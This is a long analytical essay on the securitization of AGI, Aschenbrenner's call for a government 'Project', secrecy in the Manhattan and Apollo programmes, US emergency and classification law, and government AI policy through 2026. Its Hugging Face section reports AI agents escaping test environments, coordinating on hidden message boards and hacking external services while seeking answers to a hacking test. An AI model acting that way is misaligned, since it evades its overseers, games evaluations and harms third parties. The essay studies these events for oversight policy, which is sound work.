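A critic who applied securitization theory to *Situational Awareness* in July 2024 found that Aschenbrenner uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. The critic judged that 3 of the 7 uses of "existential" refer to an existential race with China, and only 1 refers unambiguously to the danger that AGI poses to humanity.

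These numbers are decent evidence of emphasis, and they match a reading of the text, but they are weaker evidence about the referent object. A search for "humanity" misses the five uses of "mankind" in the three parts of Situational Awareness discussed above. Some of the 31 uses are part of the phrase "national security state", which refers to a group of institutions rather than to something in danger. One use of "existential" describes how close COVID-19 had to come before Washington reacted. The critic's reading of each use is therefore more informative than the totals.

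Even perfect counts would omit most of what securitization theory covers, including whether the writer is warning, recommending or merely reporting, and whether an audience agreed. An essay attacking the national security framing would also score highly for "national security", as the critic's own essay does.

### Larger collections of texts

Two studies have analyzed official and expert language more systematically. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 American speech acts from government institutions, technical organizations and experts, and the press. They marked passages with thirty codes, such as "threat", "adversary" and "regulation", and measured how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together. They distinguished threat-based language about an identifiable enemy, urgency and exceptional measures from risk-based language about underlying causes, precaution and regulation.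 They treat both as securitization, although Corry calls the risk-based kind riskification.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found both kinds of security language within the American government. In a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarization accounted for 10.67% of all codings and regulation for 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. Two of the 25 texts fit ordinary politics better than either kind. Most of the technical organizations treated humanity as the referent object, but Aschenbrenner was one of the exceptions. The researchers suspected that threat language was more common under Trump's first administration than under Biden's, but they had too few texts to be sure.

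The contrast between the commission and the executive order is partly one of genre, since executive orders are meant to impose rules and a national security commission's job is to think about adversaries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells selected government documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so their percentages do not measure how common security language is in American AI policy overall. They also studied speakers, so they found securitizing moves but no evidence about which ones succeeded.

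Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China for 2023 to 2025. They passed a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms fell inside it together. To separate meaningful pairs from pairs of merely common words, they used normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

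Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. The score is 0 if two words appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if neither appears without the other. Guo and Zhang then built a network from the higher-scoring pairs and looked for the terms with the most connections.

The best-connected term was "risk" in the American texts, "high risk" in the European ones and *anquan*, which means both safety and security, in the Chinese ones. The closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" in Europe (0.517) and "robustness" in the United States (0.383), while the closest neighbour of *anquan* was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use a shared vocabulary for different things, Europe for a product to certify, the United States for a system to make reliable and China for a part of the social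 order to keep stable.

The American result is fragile because it probably rests on a single appearance of "robustness" in the whole American collection. The word occurs in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety", and a 15-word window that moves forward one word at a time includes each word 15 times. The European result looks much more reliable, with "health" occurring in 975 windows.

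Guo and Zhang also start from the premise that all three governments have already securitized AI, but their findings fit it badly. European conformity assessments and American rules for employment and finance look like ordinary regulation or riskification. China's focus on stability is closer to a security logic, though its measures also include filing, grading and labelling. None of this is about AGI in particular. Together, the two studies suggest that emergency language came more from advisory bodies and outside experts than from the texts governments used to regulate AI, although neither method would detect secret measures.

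Security talk about AI predates the American argument over AGI. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng argued that China's central government presented AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness and the regime's concern for its own security made this easier. Beijing mainly wanted effort from this audience, so the case does not fit the picture of a president seeking permission to break rules. It also complicates Aschenbrenner's claim that the Chinese Communist Party had yet to wake up to AGI, though Zeng was writing about AI in general.

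### Does Aschenbrenner create what he predicts?

Aschenbrenner anticipates the charge of advocacy in Situational Awareness, writing that "my main claim is not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that some form of government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028, whether anyone likes it or not. The critic replies that the series is performative, and helps bring about the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner claims only to describe. This reply makes one claim about the text, that it is more than a forecast, and another about its effects.

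Even if the main claim of Aschenbrenner's series is descriptive, the rest of the series clearly advocates for the project he predicts. He says that if the project is inevitable, then "earlier seems better". He also says that America must lead, and that AI companies have a duty to work with the military and the intelligence agencies.

The charge about effects requires evidence that the series caused a project that would otherwise have come later or not at all. The Commission called for its Manhattan Project five months after Aschenbrenner described his, but that sequence alone proves little, because most people would think of the Manhattan Project first when looking for a comparison. The critic admitted in 2024 that it was unclear how seriously anyone outside AI safety circles took Aschenbrenner. By November 2025, Lindsay (2025) referred to "a popular essay" by him in *AGI Eschatology and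 Security Scatology*, but the essay's popularity does not show that the officials who would have to act accepted its claims.

Aschenbrenner's history of the atomic bomb gives some support to each side. Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb was possible, and drafted the letter that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. The government formed a committee, and Enrico Fermi waited months to receive $6,000 for his research. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941, after further results and a British report that a bomb was inevitable. So warnings achieved little while the evidence was thin, as Aschenbrenner would expect. But the evidence was not enough by itself. The American committee ignored the British report for months, and people had to keep pressing the case.

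He again expects people to be persuaded mainly by events, such as startling gains in capability, a demonstration that AI can help novices make bioweapons or hack critical systems, or perhaps the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories. If a project followed such events, it would fit his forecast, and his influence would not be needed to explain it. If it began before them and officials repeated his arguments, that would be much better evidence for the critic. The period he named runs to 2028, so the question is still open.

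Aschenbrenner's "inevitable" is also a looser claim than it sounds, because he leaves open when the project will begin, which countries will join and whether it will be competent. An essay might influence any of these. He tells his readers that the fate of the world rests on them for the next few years, which makes little sense if they cannot alter the outcome. Even if he is right that governments will eventually step in, he could be partly responsible for how and when they do.

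The claim that AGI is an emergency seems most likely to be self-fulfilling in the case of China. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Beijing had not yet grasped the importance of AGI, but he advised Americans to assume that it would and that it would then mount an all-out effort. A public American crash programme would make that outcome more likely. The critic similarly argues that a state which considers supremacy in AGI necessary for survival will race even without a serious competitor. Aschenbrenner answers that rising capabilities and revenues will alert Beijing anyway. He may be right, but the American programme would still affect how soon Beijing noticed and what it concluded about American intentions.

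### If the danger is real

Defenders of the security framing answer more directly that these authors are describing a strategic fact. Situational Awareness ends with the question "What if we're right?" If superintelligence would allow one state to disarm another, that was true before Aschenbrenner wrote about it, and a government that ignored the danger because the language was alarming would be making a terrible mistake. Securitization theory cannot determine whether the danger exists.

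In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that an AI treaty would be unstable even between governments that both took the dangers of AI seriously. His argument assumes that a lead of a few months would be decisive. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could reduce their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side almost nothing. On Aschenbrenner's assumption, a government that cheated on an AI treaty would gain a decisive advantage, and each side would know that the other was tempted to cheat.

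Aschenbrenner's argument depends mostly on assumptions about how quickly AI could produce a military lead. The Gulf War shows that a technological lead of twenty or thirty years can decide a battle, but not that a year or two of AI progress would produce such a lead. Automated research would have to accelerate enormously, and its results would have to be tested, manufactured and adopted by armies just as quickly. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that nobody knows what frictions could slow this down, but thinks a billion superintelligent scientists would overcome enough of them.

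Lindsay, a scholar of technology and international security, rejects the premise. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, if AGI means one system that exceeds people in every area of thought. Like Leicht, he points out that AI companies and defence suppliers stand to gain from the fear, and he adds weapons procurement offices to the list. He uses "securitization" to mean exaggerating a threat, which is not what Wæver meant by it.

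The incentives, which also apply to Aschenbrenner because his investment firm depends on AI, are a good reason to check the claims but cannot prove them false. Lindsay's stronger argument is that computers do not care about anything, so the judgement needed in war will stay with people. But a system would not have to care about a war to design a better missile or find a weakness in an enemy's network. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on machines being able to do research, and Lindsay's account of judgement in command does little to rule that out. Lindsay's near-zero estimate is much more confident than a short essay can justify, and he partly concedes this when he says he cannot do justice to the underlying questions.

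Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept most of the strategic claim but still think a Manhattan Project would be a mistake, because the more decisive the advantage AGI offers, the stronger a rival's reason to attack before anyone gains it. Aschenbrenner also expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous". He would answer with better security and a longer lead, but China would have to hold off from attacking while the United States built that lead, and the stakes he describes give China strong reason to attack.

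## How an AGI megaproject would move AI out of ordinary politics

Even if China held off while the United States built its lead, the project would change politics at home. Critics worry that a government which treats AGI as an emergency will build it in secret, and that people working in secret will miss something important. Their argument has four premises:

1. A government can justify an AGI megaproject only as a matter of national survival.
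2. That justification puts the project under security institutions.
3. Those institutions have rules that shut out outside scrutiny.
4. Less scrutiny makes a dangerous mistake more likely.

If all of this is true, a project meant to keep the country safe would make a catastrophe more likely. Critics allege other harms too, including schedule pressure, vested interests, a drift towards weapons and hostile reactions from rivals, but the argument does not depend on them.

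### From survival to secrecy to error

The case for the survival premise is mainly political. Leicht observed in 2025 that taking over AI would require a lot of federal money and heavy interference with private firms, and that Washington's governing coalition had little interest in either. He thought national security concerns might still overcome that reluctance, especially after an external shock. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects fear to have the effect it had in early 2020, when Congress went from near-indifference about COVID-19 to appropriating more than a tenth of GDP within weeks.

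The cost alone would not require a government to claim that survival is at stake, though. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a unified project could reach, by the end of 2027, a scale of training that an earlier Epoch study had considered for the end of the decade, at an annual cost that would be a smaller share of GDP than NASA's during the Apollo programme. A government might also see no need for a project. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* points out that armies depend on electricity, steel, computing and the internet, yet the state mostly buys these as a customer. This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner's claim that a project is inevitable, but it doesn't address how a government that did want one would justify it.

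A project justified by survival has to guard what it builds. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year of work on how to secure such a project, asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading laboratory. Aschenbrenner argues that security alone makes a government project necessary. He expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside secure rooms and less freedom to leave the job, measures that few organizations outside the security agencies know how to manage.

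However, Congress has removed a weapon of national survival from military control before, when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bomb programme from the Army to a civilian commission. The same Act created an unusually strict secrecy rule, so civilian management did not bring openness. Giving up the premise about security institutions would therefore weaken the critics' argument less than one might expect.

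Leicht gives the clearest account of how secrecy shuts people out. Officials can dismiss an expert's objection because the expert has not seen the real capabilities. They can also declare the balance between risks and benefits a matter of national security, which removes it from public accountability. Policy organizations and commentators lose their part in the debate because they have no access to the operations they are discussing.

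The best objection is that outsiders already see rather little. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guesses in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before a company announces it. He expects the leaders of any AGI project to keep their secret longer. Companies already keep secrets, but the state can impose harsher penalties for revealing them. An employee who tells a journalist about a hazard at a private laboratory mostly risks his job and a lawsuit, whereas one who discloses classified information may go to prison.

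The evidence that secrecy causes technical mistakes is more anecdotal. During the Second World War, the Army did not tell workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, why they were enriching uranium. When the physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos, he found them handling it in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because they did not know that much less uranium is needed for one when it is dissolved in water. Richard Feynman, whom Los Alamos sent to help, later recalled that the officers agreed to explain the danger only after he said the laboratory could not otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety.

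The Manhattan Project's most frightening safety question was also settled in secret. Some of its physicists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, did the calculations and correctly concluded that it would not. But they could rely on well-established physics. Kokotajlo argues that AI has no comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will acquire in training, so a small group would have to rely more on speculation. If he is right, the physicists' success is weak evidence that a closed AGI project would catch its own errors.

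### Who knew about the bomb

Aschenbrenner writes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he thinks the country should avoid repeating this. He slightly overstates the secrecy, since Henry Wallace, vice president until January 1945, had belonged since 1941 to the small group that set atomic policy. His successor, Harry Truman, knew almost nothing about the project. As a senator in 1943, Truman had asked about a huge, unexplained plant in Washington State, but Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman received his first full briefing nearly two weeks after he became president.

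The Army spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project and hid the money among ordinary items in the military budget. In 1944, when the sums had become hard to hide, Stimson and his colleagues told a few leaders of the House and then of the Senate, who got the funding approved without debate. Most other members voted for the money without knowing about the weapon. Kokotajlo claims that officials hid the project from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding. Officials certainly worried about Congress. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilization, warned Roosevelt that a failed project would face relentless investigation.

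Soviet intelligence had sources inside Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Kokotajlo says Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, and this is surely true of nearly every member of Congress.

Secrecy also limited what the scientists inside could do. In the Franck Report of June 1945, James Franck and six colleagues in Chicago urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited ground before using it against Japan, and warned of a nuclear arms race. The Interim Committee, which advised the president on nuclear matters, had a panel of four physicists. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that they were not full members, that their advice was not binding, and that officials created the panel partly to appease worried scientists. The panel considered a demonstration but recommended direct military use.

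In July, Leo Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition went through the Army, where General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until August. Truman almost certainly never read it. Szilard could not appeal to voters or to most of Congress, because the bomb's existence was secret.

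Public debate might not have changed the decision. In a Gallup poll taken after the bombings that August, 85% of Americans approved of them. But nobody had asked the public beforehand whether the United States should start the arms race that Franck predicted.

### A crash programme in public

Not every state crash programme needs a claim about survival or ends in secrecy. Apollo cost far more than the Manhattan Project, had a deadline and was meant to beat a rival superpower, but it didn't need such a claim or end in secrecy.

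In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress for money to put a man on the Moon. He linked space to the contest between freedom and tyranny, but his case rested on leadership and prestige, and hardly anyone thought the United States would fall if a Soviet cosmonaut landed first. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the programme was politicized but not securitized. Congress debated its budget every year and cut it in 1963.

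Security institutions did not take over Apollo either. NASA was a civilian agency, and the 1958 law that created it required it to share information about its work as widely as practicable. An Air Force general, Samuel Phillips, managed Apollo from 1964, and many of its contractors also built missiles. But people did not need a security clearance to criticise the programme, and former President Eisenhower called it a waste of money.

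Outside scrutiny continued even after the programme's worst failure. In January 1967 a fire during a launch pad test killed three astronauts sealed in a capsule filled with pure oxygen. NASA published a long report within three months, and senators questioned its officials in public. Senator Walter Mondale asked about a harsh review of the main contractor that Phillips had carried out in 1965. NASA's administrator, James Webb, was reluctant to acknowledge the review, but Mondale had the standing to press for it. Engineers then redesigned the hatch, removed flammable materials and changed the cabin air used at launch.

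In 1961 a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and the authorities kept his death secret until 1986. American engineers already knew that oxygen fires were dangerous, so the news might not have saved the Apollo crew, but it would have given worried engineers a recent death to point to.

The survival premise therefore does not hold as a general rule, as Apollo shows. The rest of the argument depends on a survival claim, because without one nothing forces the programme under the control of security officials. The critics have to narrow their argument to projects whose sponsors expect a decisive weapon, which still includes Aschenbrenner's plan.

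An AGI project would probably also be more secretive than Apollo for practical reasons. A thief needs only computers to use stolen model weights, while a spy with plans for the lunar module would still have needed a space industry to build one. Crowds could watch Apollo rockets launch, but people outside a data centre can't see that a model has become much more capable, so an AGI project as open as Apollo would have to publish its progress deliberately while still guarding the weights.

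### What the law allows

An American president could take most of the steps towards a closed project under existing laws. He would probably begin by declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which he can do without asking Congress. This activates powers in more than a hundred other statutory provisions. He must name the powers he intends to use and renew the declaration every year. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but he can veto that vote. He could also invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows him to block transactions in which foreigners have an interest if the threat comes largely from abroad. He could use it to cut a laboratory off from foreign investors, but it gives him little control over a purely American business.

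Congress would have to fund the project, because the Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation. But Congress can keep the appropriation secret by putting the figures in a classified annex, and the Defense Department has special access programmes for its most closely guarded work. The Secretary of Defense normally reports on these programmes to the defence committees, but may report on some only to each committee's chair and senior minority member. Aschenbrenner wants more openness than this, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

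An AGI megaproject would lead to classification. Under President Obama's 2009 executive order, officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A private laboratory's discoveries therefore mostly stay outside this system until the laboratory takes a government contract. The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal a mistake. It also exempts basic research with no clear link to national security, but after a declared AGI emergency officials could find such a link almost anywhere. To see classified material, a researcher needs a clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a work-related reason. She has little recourse if the government refuses her a clearance. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the board that hears civil servants' appeals could not review the merits of a refusal.

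The "restricted data" rule is stricter. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, applies it to information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing their fuel, or using that fuel to generate energy. The information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works alone and has never had a government contract. In 1979 the government used the rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the rule violates the First Amendment.

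The rule does not cover AI, and only Congress could extend it. Under an equivalent rule for AGI, a student who found a better training method at home could commit a crime by posting it online. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, since researchers around the world share ideas about AI and arrive at similar ones independently. But it would cover the private research that the 2009 order leaves out.

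The president would use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to direct companies. The DX rating proposed by the US-China commission depends on the same act. It lets him require a firm to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other orders. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities, but to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and critical and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without disrupting that market. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a government could use these powers to take up so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a leading model, which would give it something like nationalization without ownership of the laboratories.

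Hastings-Woodhouse says that the feasibility of such measures is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Most of the Act also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to force the AI laboratories to merge would have to explain why that ruling did not apply.

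The government can restrict publication without a new secrecy law. A contract can require researchers to submit papers for review before publishing them. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order a private inventor to keep an invention secret if an agency considers disclosure dangerous, but this affects only people who apply for patents. Export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California as an export to that employee's country. These rules generally exempt published research, which could give a laboratory a reason to publish unless its contract forbids publication.

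The final step, narrowing who may judge safety, needs no separate order. If researchers need clearances to read the evidence and permission to discuss it, only the project's staff, some officials and the few legislators the executive has briefed can judge safety. In court, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence from people who sue it. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to bring the White House in early and ask for help with security, so that when an employee later reports a danger, the president's first thought will be that the employee is a traitor.

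Lawyers could defend nearly every one of these steps as routine, though several would meet Floyd's criteria for extraordinary measures.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People outside OpenAI learned what had happened in stages:

- In May, agents at OpenAI began using unauthorized message boards, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.
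- In mid-July, Hugging Face detected an intruder and stopped it. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company told users about an AI-driven intrusion and said it had informed law enforcement.
- On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were its own models. They had been looking for the answers to a hacking test and had reached the internet through an unknown flaw in a software server.
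- On 28 July, OpenAI identified the flawed product as Artifactory and said that the models had also used accounts on four other services. It now described the more capable of the models involved as an internal prototype that it had never meant to release.
- On 5 August, OpenAI told a security conference about the agents' secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).
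- On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups, published 91 pages of their own. Readers learned that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.
- On 31 August, members of the House received some of the internal logs that they had wanted by 24 August, as Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports.
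- On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry with 16 questions and a deadline of 1 October. A day later, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models.

If the agents had belonged to a classified government project, the break-in might not have happened, because such a project would probably have kept its computers off the internet. This is a serious point in favour of such a project, although a private company could also keep its computers offline.

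If the agents had escaped anyway, Hugging Face's security staff would still have noticed them, because a government laboratory's secrecy rules do not stop a victim from detecting an attack. The public might have learned of the attack but not who was behind it. Something similar happened with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. A security company in Belarus found it in 2010 and journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

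A classified project would most likely have prevented OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, because it revealed both a failure and the capabilities of an unreleased model. Such a project might not even have warned Artifactory's maker, since when American agencies find an unknown software flaw, officials from several departments decide whether to report it or keep it for intelligence work.

If the project had been a secret defence programme, METR and Redwood could still have investigated it if their researchers had held clearances, perhaps with better access than they got. But the public would probably not have seen the 91-page assessment, and Hawley, who relied on it in his letter, would have had much less to ask about. He also chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, while a secret defence project would report mainly to other committees, behind closed doors. Van Hollen's request is different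 because federal security agencies would presumably have had access to a government project from the start.

The investigation was far from open, though. OpenAI requested the outside analysis and limited it to 7–13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three people working at OpenAI for a total of six days. It states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The investigators did not establish when OpenAI first knew about the agents' behaviour. Hawley complained that they could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and Representative Greg Casar objected that supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. METR itself wants future investigators to have the ability to run the models, read complete transcripts,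 interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The case gives the critics only partial support, because a private company kept much of the evidence to itself without the state's help. Still, seven weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure, senators of both parties were demanding answers, and Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. If the case had been classified, the public argument would have been about an unexplained intrusion, if it had happened at all.

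### Openness or better insiders

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI was dangerous because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. In the AI Futures Project essay, he fears that a few dozen people will have to judge whether a superhuman system is trustworthy, under pressure to believe that it is. Even if they judge correctly, they will control a system that could help them seize power.

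He wants companies to report their best internal results once their models pass certain benchmarks, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, without publishing the weights. Companies would also publish a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe, and let employees criticize it in public. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety evidence. That range is a guess, but even its lower end would be a large gain if insiders had made a mistake that an outsider could find.

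Kokotajlo's comparison with Soviet spying does not cover everyone who might benefit from openness. A smaller company or a terrorist group has no agents inside the laboratories, and might learn from a published result which line of research works. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks the benefits are worth it. His case seems stronger for sharing safety arguments and test results than for giving thousands of people access to the models, because some of those people would work for competitors.

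Hastings-Woodhouse instead assumes that the government has centralized AGI, takes no position on whether it should, and asks how to make the project safer. Her main proposal is a civilian-led board of technical experts whose decisions an act of Congress would make binding. Before training a large model, using it internally or giving it new permissions, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, and work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but prolonging the halt would require approval from someone more senior.

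She also wants a team that only estimates risk, an internal audit team to check that the project follows its own rules, and perhaps a special inspector general. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to resolve them, not just note them. She bases this on a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. She finds current whistleblower law inadequate. It protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about whether one exists.

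These proposals answer part of Leicht's complaint about expertise. The board would know the real capabilities, so officials could not dismiss it as uninformed. Unlike private laboratories today, a single project could also set a threshold for pausing without fear that a less careful American company would overtake it. Hastings-Woodhouse would place research on verifying international agreements outside the core project, under looser clearance rules, so that foreign scientists could take part.

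They do much less about democratic oversight. The public would get redacted reports from inspectors but could not examine the safety cases or choose the acceptable level of risk. Hastings-Woodhouse also limits the board to technical safety and leaves the strategic use of AGI to other officials. Such a board would have had no authority over what Franck and Szilard objected to in 1945, which was how the government would use a working bomb. She acknowledges that the two kinds of decision overlap, and says that the danger of concentrated power deserves serious attention beyond what she gives it.

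Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses will probably be necessary, because nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A board that took its job seriously might therefore stop the project for months, although the project's whole justification was that the country must not come second. The board would survive that conflict only if it had legal authority that the president could not simply override. Congress would have to grant this authority before or during the emergency, when many of its members had just accepted that survival depended on speed.

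## How far governments have accepted the claim

By early December 2026, no American president had declared AI a national emergency, so Congress had not yet had to choose between speed and an independent safety board. Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency in a speech on 2 December, but Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can make the formal declaration. No vote followed the speech, and Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had been in a Senate committee since September. He planned to bring it back in January, when Democrats would control both chambers.

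The executive branch had done a good deal about AI since 2024. Twice it treated a single company in ways that look more like emergency rule than anything the president had said about AI. To judge each measure, an analyst has to ask whether officials justified it by citing a threat to survival, who accepted that justification, and whether officials broke normal rules.

### The evidence of March 2025

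Leicht thought in March 2025 that the United States was doing little to treat AI as a security issue. The Pentagon's AI contracts were small. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, often warned about the security risks of advancing AI but avoided suggesting that the government should drive its development. When President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits, even though OpenAI stressed the geopolitical ones. Leicht thought a president who wanted to securitize AI would probably have used the occasion to do so, and doubted that Trump was just being subtle.

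Pentagon contracts with AI companies stayed small. In June and July 2025 it offered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to $200 million each, together about a thousandth of one year's defence budget. The Army also made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels that June, but this falls far short of the movement of leading researchers that Leicht was watching for.

His Stargate evidence is weaker. Trump declared a national energy emergency the day before the launch, and at the launch he promised to use emergency declarations to help get the project's electricity supply built. AI companies therefore stood to gain from emergency powers at the start of Trump's term. But the declared emergency was an energy shortage, and Trump presented AI as one of the things that needed the electricity.

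Leicht's commercial argument has held up best. Unlike the atomic bomb, AI earns money while it is being developed, so investors fund progress that a government would otherwise have to pay for. A government that took over the laboratories might scare off those investors and end the competition that keeps American models ahead. He added that the United States still led in AI, which the military did not run, while China was catching up with many of the American technologies already under military control. Companies were still setting the pace in December 2026. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks before training the company's next model, and that Amazon released an open model for anyone to modify.

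Leicht was less accurate about military value. He thought progress in general AI systems was worth much more to the economy than to the armed forces, and noted that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke of its immediate value in terms of data analysis. But by the summer of 2026 officials were worried about models that could find and exploit software flaws. Intelligence agencies care a great deal about this ability, and models gain it through the same ordinary progress in programming that customers pay for.

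### A Manhattan Project in name

In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, which has a classified annex. He told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the technology faster and to help protect American developers from foreign spies, and he warned that the country could otherwise lose ground to its rivals. But he relied on voluntary testing of models and gave a civilian institute the main role in it. His administration also forbade some military uses in an accompanying framework, such as removing human control from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Biden thus gave security agencies more work under existing law but did not claim that the country's survival was at stake.

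Trump used stronger words in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, where he called global technological dominance a national security imperative, but the measures were mostly ones that businesses would welcome. The White House's later *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the plan as a call to examine and remove burdensome regulations. The plan also encourages companies to publish model weights, which is nearly the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wants. One recommendation does prepare for an emergency, by having the Pentagon agree in advance with cloud companies on priority access to computing power during a major conflict. In that emergency, AI would be a resource rather than the threat.

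The Genesis Mission sounds most like Aschenbrenner's Project. In the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 24 November 2025), Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Unlike the US-China commission, he did not mention AGI. He told the Energy Department to build a computing platform that scientists could use to train models on federal data and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, critical materials and biotechnology, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

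Trump gave the department no new powers and repeatedly limited the work to existing law and available appropriations. Congress could stop the mission by declining to fund it. A Paris School researcher would be more interested in the rules for outside users and collaborators, whom the department must vet strictly and hold to its classification and export-control requirements. Such rules are normal at laboratories that also work on nuclear weapons, but they could bring university scientists and AI companies under security routines they would not have met elsewhere.

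A month later Trump used national security as a reason to regulate AI less. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he claimed that leadership in AI would promote "national and economic security and dominance", and he set out to challenge state laws that regulate it. Trump concluded from the rivalry with China that officials should not hinder the companies, whereas Aschenbrenner had used that rivalry to argue for a government project.

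### Two actions against Anthropic

The two measures that departed furthest from normal practice both affected Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The US government responded by putting the company on a supply chain blacklist, due to take effect later that year, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

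American procurement law describes a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system the military relies on. That description fits a hostile foreign manufacturer much better than an American company that openly refuses to sell its product for certain uses. By Floyd's criteria the blacklisting was probably extraordinary, since officials used part of the security apparatus in a kind of dispute it was not designed for. But they did not need to claim that AGI threatened the nation, because the dispute was over who decides how an army may use a tool it has bought.

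The Anthropic case also shows a limit of measuring securitization by the size of contracts. Losing one Pentagon contract would hardly have hurt a company of Anthropic's size, but a blacklist can also cost it business with other defence suppliers. The government therefore had far more influence over Anthropic than its spending on the company would suggest.

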